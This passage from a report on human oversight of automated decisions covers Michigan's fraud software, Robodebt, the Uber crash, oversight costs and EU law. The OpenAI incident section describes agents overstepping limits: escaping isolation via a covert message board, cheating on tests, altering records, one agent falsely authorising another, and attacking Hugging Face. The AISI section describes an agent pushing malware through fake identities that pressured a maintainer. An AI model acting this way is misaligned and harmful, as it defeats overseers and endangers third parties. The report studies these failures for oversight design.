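| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages imply that the agency reversed about 34,000 findings that the software made alone and about 10,000 that involved an investigator. It expected to refund more than $20.8 million.

Other published error rates are higher. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives 93%, based on an earlier review of only some of the cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes 92% to the state auditor, but that was the share of appeals in which the fraud finding did not stand. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so 85% is probably a better guide to the program's decisions as a whole.

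The 85% and 44% figures come from the agency's review of its own work. A reversal doesn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

The investigators' real effect could have been much larger or much smaller than the roughly halved error rate suggests, because the review included only cases that ended in a penalty. It left out any accusation that an investigator examined and dropped. Suppose the program sent investigators 1,000 accusations, of which 850 were wrong, the same share as among its own decisions. If the investigators kept all 150 sound accusations and 44% of their final findings were wrong, they must have dropped about 732 of the 850 wrong ones, or 86%.

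But the agency doesn't explain how it chose which cases to refer to investigators. If it referred only the cases with better evidence, 44% of the accusations may have been wrong from the start, and the investigators may have stopped none of them. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether the investigators stopped any wrong accusations.

The reasons for the reversals are better evidence of what an investigator could have done. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives those reasons as of about halfway through the agency's review of the cases with staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding rested on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first eight weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the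 other five. Averaged over thirteen weeks, the wages come to $400 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming to be unemployed.

The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Until then it was the agency's own method, so an investigator who followed the rules would have repeated the program's mistake. In terms of the formal models, the two checks missed the same errors, so more investigators with the same instructions would have helped very little.

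An investigator had a better chance of catching the errors in the remaining cases. In 15% of the reversals, the agency learned something new by contacting the claimant, which somebody could have done before accusing them. In another 5%, the agency had not overpaid the person, so there could be no fraud. A careful investigator might have caught those errors in the file.

People could in theory appeal, but the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give many of the accused proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. Human review after the decision therefore also existed partly in name only.

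In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the program decide fraud cases alone, but mistakes continued. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of cases. That figure can't be compared with the 44% because it covers more than fraud and includes only decisions that reached a judge. It is still a poor record for an agency that had put people back in charge of its fraud decisions.

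### Robodebt

Australia made a very similar error on a national scale with its Robodebt scheme, which compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with tax records and treated a year's income as if it had been earned evenly. Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the first half of a year, then received benefits and earned nothing in the second. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that income is $500 per fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden earnings for half the year and receives a demand for repayment.

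The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023 with 57 recommendations. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) reports that the Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the phase called Online Compliance Intervention. The government therefore sent out debt notices based on wrong or wrongly applied data without anyone reviewing them. According to the Commission's report, a compliance officer's job included investigating cases, checking for discrepancies and contacting the people concerned. An officer who did that for the student would have asked when the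 $13,000 was earned, and a payslip would have settled the matter.

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summarised the inquiry's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop." That is a fair reading of the findings, but the inquiry's main recommendation on automation was that government departments that automate decisions should give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language, and let independent experts examine the rules. The inquiry also recommended a body to monitor automated decisions across government, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A department could follow all of this advice without having an official approve each debt.

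Robodebt gives good reason to look beyond approvals. BTW Media points out that the scheme was never a single autonomous machine. It began with a manual process in 2015, moved online in 2016 and later involved staff more. The Commission's finding on legality concerns the basis of the scheme, which an official can apply as faithfully as a computer. One lawyer with the power to stop the scheme before it started could have prevented more harm than a large staff who had to accept the averaged figures.

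Case-by-case review can still expose a bad rule if reviewers are allowed to question it and somebody listens. A compliance officer who kept finding that averaged incomes didn't match people's payslips would have had strong evidence against averaging. Individual appeals can also expose a bad rule, but *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) raises the problem of how one person's successful review would lead to a correction for everyone else. Without a way to make that happen, a department can refund the people who complain and keep charging those who don't.

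### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with the research group Redwood Research.

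Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to cheat. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

No single person could have followed all this as it happened. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Reading them at ten seconds each would have taken about 39 hours a day, and the messages were only part of what the agents did. METR's investigators knew what to look for, but they still had to give much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the records were also partly false, because the agents under investigation had experimented with altering them and succeeded, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of transcripts.

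People did, however, have earlier chances to step in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

- In late May, while the company was training new models, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On July 4, heavy activity by agents put one of the company's internal services out of action. Security staff responded the next day, repaired the service and removed some of the access that agents had gained.
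- The tests then resumed. The leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance.
- By July 8 the agents had rebuilt their message board, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face.
- On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests.

The staff who intervened on July 5 could have kept the tests switched off, but they didn't know enough to see a reason to. Pausing the tests would also have caused little disruption compared with stopping a service that customers rely on. So the most useful human decision was whether to restart the tests, and making it well required one person who knew about both the message board and the outage.

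OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response." *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that the full technical report uses "could have" instead, which sounds less like a failure of duty. But the team in May saw a few odd events among a huge number of ordinary ones, and the importance of the odd ones is much easier to see now.

OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how much warning the software would have given in July, because OpenAI has since improved it using what it learned from the incident. METR's investigation can't settle the question, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave the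 effectiveness of safeguards outside its scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Even a modest version of such software might have been enough if a person had acted on the alert. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Agents went on misusing the company's systems through June after the signs in late May, but now staff should pause the activity after a serious warning even if nobody yet understands it. The company eventually wants software to shut down severe cases by itself.

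An agent hesitated before taking an action against Hugging Face because it recognised that it had no authorisation. Another agent, which had no right to authorise the action, then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. The first agent had stopped to wait for permission, much as designers would want, but an approval step protects people only if the system can tell the overseer's approval from anyone else's.

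### The Uber crash in Tempe

In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the overseer was the safety driver, or operator. The US safety board's report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced the operator:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
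|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The software detected the pedestrian, but never correctly identified what it had detected |
| 3.9 | The car left a bend, and an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in view |
| About 2 | Full braking could still have stopped the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent, but did not brake hard |
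| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A person at this stage could therefore have prevented the death. The operator knew the system, was not tired and had working controls, but was not paying attention, so this was not a pure moral crumple zone.

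The safety board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also held Uber responsible for creating the conditions for it. About five months earlier, the company had gone from two operators in each car to one. The second operator had recorded information about the drive, and having them there had also reminded the first to pay attention. Uber had cameras in the cars, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and they spent nearly a third of the whole trip looking down. If such behaviour was usual, a supervisor who checked even a small sample of recordings would have had a good chance of spotting it.

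The design also depended heavily on the operator. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second, partly to avoid braking for false alarms and partly to let the operator take control. If braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the car's speed. According to the report, Uber had turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radar signals. The company was relying on the operator to make up for the loss of that safeguard.

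Uber's software could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. Its operators had encountered such pedestrians, and their training covered the situation. The company therefore knew about this hazard, which its software handled badly, and left it to an operator who would have nothing to do on most trips.

Citing evidence from many industries, the investigators write that "humans are very poor" at watching an automated system for failures. Yet they did not recommend removing the operator. They welcomed Uber's decision to return to two people in each car and to install cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Uber also left the Volvo's emergency braking on when it resumed testing, and changed its own software to brake even when braking could only soften an impact. Defenders of human oversight can point out that the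 operator could have saved a life, while skeptics can respond that the improved braking might also have saved it without anyone watching.

### The code change that a reviewer refused

Oversight worked better in an incident accidentally caused by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking abilities of several AI models that had internet access and some of their safety filters turned off. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took actions outside the test's limits that were directed at real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

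In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to publicly available software. It also created false identities to pressure the software's maintainer into accepting the change, but the maintainer refused.

This was a human in the loop in the strict sense, since a proposed change to such a project has no effect until a maintainer accepts it. People could spend an hour arguing over whether the code was safe without doing any harm, because the software stayed as it was in the meantime. In Tempe, the operator had only a few seconds to act while the car kept moving.

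The maintainer also had help from the person who raised the alarm, whom Reuters (2026) identified as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas looking for projects to improve his job prospects. Demir posted a public warning that the change contained hidden malware. Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied with detailed arguments that he was wrong. He told Reuters that these made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He stood by his warning after asking Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his suspicions, which it confirmed. The maintainer eventually agreed with him and rejected the change.

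Demir had no duty to review the code, so under the stricter definitions he was not an overseer. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, and it is not known whether the maintainer would have refused without the warning. If not, a successful case of human oversight depended on a stranger who happened to have little work experience. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

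Few experiments on oversight put the reviewer under the kind of pressure that this agent's arguments did. A clerk who checks refunds may be tired or bored, but the refund agent doesn't normally invent colleagues to tell the clerk that a payment is fine. Demir got his second opinion from outside the conversation, which probably helped, because the agent was posing as two people in the discussion who disagreed with him.

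AISI's own oversight was much weaker. The unsanctioned activity took place between July 25 and 28, without any monitoring designed for the test. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th, and staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. They evidently had the authority and the means to stop an agent quickly once they knew about the problem. AISI acknowledges that live monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now introducing it. It is also restricting internet access in these tests, which would have prevented contact with the maintainer.

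AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions. It can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. The maintainer did not need to know what the agent believed, because either way the code would have been just as dangerous to the people who installed it.

### Why incident records cannot give a rate

Cases like these shouldn't be counted as wins and losses for human oversight, because governments hold large inquiries after something has gone badly wrong. Australia's inquiry into Robodebt considered 1,092 submissions and heard 115 witnesses, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. When a compliance officer phones someone, learns that the income figures are misleading and closes the file, there is nothing to investigate.

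The other cases have the same gap. Michigan's figures leave out every accusation that an investigator dropped. Uber's test cars had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times, and the safety board had no reason to count how often an operator had braked for somebody in the road. The public knows about the refused code change because a government institute caused the incident and chose to publish a report. If the same maintainer had refused a similar change from an ordinary criminal, the refusal would probably have gone unnoticed.

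Suppose that systems with an overseer attempt 1,000 dangerous actions in a year, and the overseers stop 900. Systems without an overseer attempt 100, and nobody stops any. A list of incidents would contain 100 from each group, and anyone who compared only those totals would wrongly conclude that overseers make no difference.

The record can also undercount harm, since it leaves out any that nobody notices. AISI is now rechecking its earlier tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed. The analysis of damaged files can also miss unnoticed harm.

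The record of incidents depends partly on who is willing to talk. METR's investigators say they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgments in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but OpenAI chose to let them in, agreed the scope with them and could remove confidential information from their report. A company with a more embarrassing incident might never have invited them.

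Incident databases add their own errors. The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) is an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, with a summary written by AI. It describes the agent as "developed by a British government lab", but the lab was testing a model made by Anthropic. It also classifies the attempt as having caused harm, although AISI's investigation found no evidence of real-world harm. A researcher who counted such entries to find out which developers' systems do the most damage would have attributed this incident to the wrong developer.

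Case reports are still the best source on how oversight fails, because they follow a single chain of events in enough detail to show what went wrong. An employer can use them to ask whether the overseer applies the same faulty rule as the software, whether the person who decides to restart a system would hear about last month's warning, and whether anyone checks that the overseer is looking.

To learn how often its overseers succeed, an organisation has to record the harm they prevent. The refund shop could log every payment that a clerk holds back and find out later whether it was wrong. It could also check a random sample of approved payments to estimate how many errors the clerks missed. The shop could then calculate a catch rate from the two figures.

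## What oversight costs and who bears it

To decide whether an overseer is worth having, an organisation needs to know both how much harm oversight prevents and what burdens it imposes. The most obvious burden is the cost of wages. Oversight also slows work, takes up skilled people's attention and depends on abilities that automation erodes. Some of these burdens fall on people who had no say in how much oversight there would be.

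### The European estimate

While the European Union was preparing its AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, the European Commission paid for a study of what the law would cost businesses. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, put human oversight at €7,764 a year for an average AI system worth €170,000:

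- €6,400 for a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time
- €500 for software, for instance to detect anomalies
- €864 for 27 hours of staff time on hiring, software upgrades and training, at €32 an hour

A tenth of a full-time job is about 45 minutes a day, enough for a clerk in the refund shop to check 45 of the day's 1,000 refunds at one minute each. Checking all 1,000, every day of the year, would cost about $122,000 at $20 an hour. The European estimate therefore fits selective oversight, or a system that makes a few dozen decisions a day, but is far too low for continuous oversight of a busy system.

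Renda and colleagues acknowledge how uncertain the estimate is. Human oversight could mean that an official approves every refusal of benefits, or only that a car has a stop button. They didn't know how many existing systems lacked adequate oversight, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful, or whether companies would have to redesign their products. Most experts at a workshop also thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. At twice that rate, the total would be about €15,000.

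The estimate also leaves out the cost of testing whether the overseer catches errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. A company that budgets only for the three items above will probably use a checklist.

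The public argument about these figures was over the cost of the whole Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, calculated that it would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the research institute that led the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this was grossly exaggerated. The Center had applied the costs to all AI investment, although CEPS expected only about 10% of systems to be covered, and had ignored what companies already do voluntarily. CEPS seems right on both points, though it was defending its own work and accepts that the true costs could be higher or lower. Neither total shows what continuous oversight would cost, because both start from an estimate based on 45 minutes of oversight a day.

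### Waiting for a person

When an agent needs approval, waiting for the person can cause more of the delay than the review does. An agent that asks for permission every five minutes and gets an answer in ten seconds loses two minutes an hour. If its user goes into a 50-minute meeting, the agent may be idle for most of that time.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions under automated review than under the previous default. The time this saves depends on how quickly users answer. In one example, someone who always answers within ten seconds would save less than two minutes an hour. The change matters much more when nobody is there to answer. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three code changes waiting in the morning.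 If the agent had needed approval for each step, it would have stopped at the first request.

Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, staff who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. If dropping approvals caused the whole difference, approvals had been cutting these teams' output by a fifth. That would be a large loss for a check that caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

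But people chose whether to adopt auto mode, and those who did may already have been more productive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that early adopters of AI tools at a software company had much higher output than their colleagues even before they adopted the tools. Anthropic doesn't say whether it adjusted for this, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Counting code changes also doesn't measure how useful they were or how long colleagues spent reviewing them. The real gain could be much smaller than 25%.

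Some of Anthropic's customers still require human approval where a mistake would be serious. An engineer at Gusto checks each step by hand when working on live infrastructure, and Vorwerck quotes two engineers at other companies who want to approve anything the agent sends to another person. Anthropic selected these satisfied customers, so their praise is weak evidence, but the cases where they still require approval are more informative because a vendor has little reason to invent them.

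For some tasks, any wait is too long. Respondents to the European consultation gave the examples of avoiding a road accident and high-frequency trading, where requiring a person to approve each action would remove the benefit of automation. Automated review is fast enough for more of these tasks and uses only a little extra computing for each action. Anthropic no longer charges most subscribers for that computing, so the vendor bears the cost of automated review, while human approval takes the user's time.

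### When output outruns review

Even if an agent never waits for permission, somebody may still have to review its work. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 code changes at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. By the end of the study, the average active developer was producing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

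The company's total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only to 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with, and the typical change was also longer. Review changed as follows:

| Share of all code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
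| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the total number of changes grew faster. For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but we would expect this pattern if reviewers could read only a fixed number of changes carefully and gave the others less attention.

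This may have done the company little harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, nor did the share of bug fixes after AI-written changes. Perhaps human review had been catching few serious errors, or AI review caught them instead. These measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be harder to maintain, so harm may appear later. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and the company was unusually keen on it and did not limit spending, so results may differ at other firms.

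Other evidence suggests that review has declined, but unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it.

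Automated review may not relieve human reviewers as much as employers hope. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews as AI-written changes piled up. Those who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up, perhaps because teams with the worst backlogs were the most likely to try it.

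### Practice that automation takes away

An overseer's ability to catch errors depends on practice, and automation removes much of that practice. Bainbridge described this irony in "Ironies of Automation", her 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She added that designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they don't know how to automate, such as taking over when the system fails.

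Bainbridge also saw that the problem can stay hidden for years. The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it themselves, but their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. If she is right, good oversight costs more per hour as the system improves.

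The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths. They looked only at examinations done *without* the AI, to see how the doctors performed by themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for 19 experienced doctors:

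| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. It remained when the team allowed for other factors, including patients' age and sex. According to The Hospitalist, the rate fell at every centre, though by widely varying amounts.

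But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI, so the patients examined without it might have differed between the two periods, or detection might have changed for an unrelated reason, such as the season. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the software pointing things out and searched less actively, which might be easier to reverse. The study also doesn't show that patients came to more harm. The doctors found cancer in 6 of the earlier examinations and 8 of the later ones, too few to draw any conclusion.

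*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study that directly measured this kind of skill loss. A later prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, set out to examine whether using the software improves or weakens doctors' detection of polyps of at least five millimetres over time. For now, the Polish result is a good reason for employers to test their overseers' unaided skill regularly, but it is not a good estimate of how much skill overseers will lose.

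The loss could be worth accepting if the AI finds enough extra growths while it is switched on. The loss matters more for oversight because the overseer has to find what the AI missed. In the inequality from the formal models, the catch rate would fall over time while the cost of each review stayed the same.

The loss of skill through lack of practice is strictly a cost of automation, since it occurs whether or not anyone oversees the system. An organisation that leaves the system unsupervised needs the skill only when someone suddenly has to take over, but continuous oversight requires it every day, and approving an agent's work may not preserve it. To stay in practice, a refund clerk could spend one day in ten handling complaints without the agent. At ten minutes each, that is 48 complaints in an eight-hour day, so the shop would get some useful work for the wage.

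### Who pays

The claim that oversight removes a burden is easiest to test by following the costs to each group:

| | Continuous oversight | Unsupervised operation |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Wages, training, tests and slower work | Its own losses, and repairs or compensation for errors that others prove |
| The overseer | Monotonous work, less practice and possible blame | No such job, although other staff have to deal with complaints |
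| A small organisation | Few hours of checking, but much the same fixed costs | Low running costs, but one large error could ruin it |
| The people affected | Longer waits and perhaps higher prices | Quicker decisions, but they may have to discover and contest the errors |

Oversight also gives designers extra work. According to Renda and colleagues, this includes building a way to stop the system safely, detecting anomalies and countering automation bias.

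How much a firm gains from oversight depends largely on who loses money when the system makes a mistake. In the jewellery shop, full review caught 60% of errors and cut the total cost of errors and wages from $10,000 to $5,000 a day. The shop keeps that whole saving if the errors are all overpayments.

Now suppose that all the errors are wrongly refused refunds. Without oversight, customers lose $10,000 a day and the shop keeps the money. If the clerks catch the same 60%, customers get $6,000 of it back, and the shop is $7,000 worse off after paying $1,000 in wages. A shop that considered only its own finances would not employ the clerks. It would have an incentive to check generous decisions closely and let harsh ones through.

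Complaints and compensation correct this only partly. Michigan's unemployment agency expected to refund more than $20.8 million after its false fraud findings, or about $470 for each finding it reversed. A refund returns money the agency should never have taken, but it doesn't compensate people for the months they went without it or the hours they spent clearing their names. The agency saved its staff the work of checking, while the people it accused bore much of the harm. If it had also had to compensate them for that hardship, it would have had more financial reason to check thoroughly.

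The blame an overseer may face is harder to quantify. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that accountability requires a person behind each decision. When a lift injures its passengers, the manufacturer or the maintenance company can be held responsible, although nobody approved each journey. This is a good reply to anyone who wants an overseer mainly so that there is somebody to blame, but it doesn't address the argument that an overseer is needed to prevent the injury.

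A user who supervises their own agent can bear nearly all of these costs. The Gusto engineer who checks sensitive work by hand told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." His employer pays him for the checking and limits what the agent can reach. Someone who uses an agent at home to sort their own files usually has no one to pay them for checking its work or to limit its access.

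Small organisations can often check an AI system's work cheaply but struggle to find out whether the checks are effective. A shop with 20 refunds a day could check them all in 20 minutes, for less than $7. If it planted one error per 1,000 refunds to test the clerk, it would need nearly 14 years to collect the 100 planted errors that the larger shop could collect in 100 days. It could plant errors more often, but the clerk would then be more alert than usual, and the test would overstate how many errors the clerk normally catches.

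The European study found that fixed costs are a similar problem for small developers of high-risk AI. A company with 100 staff and no existing quality-management system would pay between €264,400 and €401,450 in the first year to set one up and bring one product to market. A company with 50 staff would pay between €216,000 and €319,000, only about a fifth less. These sums cover documents, audits and maintaining the quality system, but not a person to watch an AI agent. CEPS stresses that firms which already have a quality system would pay less. Some firms told the researchers that they might avoid regulated products. Their customers would then have fewer suppliers, a loss that oversight budgets don't include.

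## What laws and official guidance require

Laws show how public bodies have weighed the benefits of human oversight against its drawbacks, though not whether oversight works. Many require only that a person can step in. Lawmakers have mostly reserved human approval of each decision for uses where a mistake could seriously harm someone, such as refusing medical treatment or identifying a person from a camera image.

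### High-risk systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Some are regulated products or their safety components, such as the software in certain medical devices. Others are used for purposes listed in an annex to the law. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, cites ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness as examples, and contrasts them with a chatbot that answers employees' general questions.

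The refund agent would therefore probably fall outside the requirement, however many payments it sends. A coding agent would probably also fall outside it in most ordinary work, although much of the evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from coding agents. Users of either agent may still want oversight, but the Act leaves that decision to them.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 puts the first duty on the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the amended text, lists what the overseer must be able to do:

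- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The first three abilities concern knowledge and attention, and the last two concern power. Together, the five abilities cover most of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. The list leaves out the overseer's intentions, so it doesn't deal with a clerk whose bonus depends on approving cases quickly.

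The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Article 14 therefore comes close to requiring that continuous oversight be *possible*, but it doesn't require anyone to check every action.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. A duty to suspend might have helped in Michigan, where an investigator who followed the rules would have repeated the software's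 mistake.

In *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło points out that Article 26 specifies who should carry out oversight but never plainly requires the deployer to have any. He still thinks the duty exists, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which have to describe the oversight measures. That seems the better reading, since it would be odd to regulate the qualifications of overseers whom nobody had to appoint. But this reading leaves a problem if a careless provider's instructions don't mention oversight.

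Wojdyło also argues that the amount of oversight should depend on whether anyone can undo the result. Suppose software monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes anyone it flags for cheating. A removed student loses the chance to take the exam, so a person should review each removal before it happens. If the result is reversible, he would accept a later review of selected cases, such as those that people challenge. Software could help the overseer but not replace them, so automated review alone would not satisfy the Act.

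He accepts that some systems will have to run more slowly as a result. This is one lawyer's interpretation, and he acknowledges others are possible. But it gives "proportionate" a workable meaning, and it fits the formal models, in which a check is easier to justify when a missed error would do more harm.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, which puts a human in the loop in the strict sense.

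The law's preamble justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* also says the rule should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays". The two people may include whoever is operating the system, and automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks.

A second check adds little if the second person simply follows the first, as nurses often do when they double-check medicines. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes an arrangement that avoids this, in which two people judge the same case without knowing each other's decision. The Act requires separate verification but doesn't explicitly say that the second person must not know what the first concluded.

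EU and national lawmakers can also exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from the two-person rule where they consider it disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of the technology, and their mistakes can deprive someone of their freedom. The exemption could therefore remove the Act's strictest check in some of the cases where it matters most.

Other safeguards still apply to the police. When they use such software after the event in a targeted search for a suspect, they usually need authorisation from a court or another authority within 48 hours. They also may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the software's output.

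### When the duties begin

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems shortly before the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026, which did not change. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

Lawmakers attributed the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The relevant standard was still in development in December 2025, according to a guideline on human oversight from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor. The delay has some justification, because a provider can't easily design for effective oversight without knowing what will count as effective, but it also leaves people without this protection for another sixteen months or more.

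Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A provider that sold its first copy in November 2027 could therefore keep selling an unchanged design without meeting Article 14. Frequent updates may bring many systems under the rules sooner. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

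The same regulation exempts industrial machinery from the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. It also weakens a general duty to train staff in AI, so employers must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but needn't guarantee a particular level. The separate requirement that overseers be competent remains. Lawmakers reduced and delayed the burden on companies but kept the principle of human oversight.

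### Approving a decision or being able to step in

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, regulates decisions instead of systems. Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but that person can then ask for a human to review the result.

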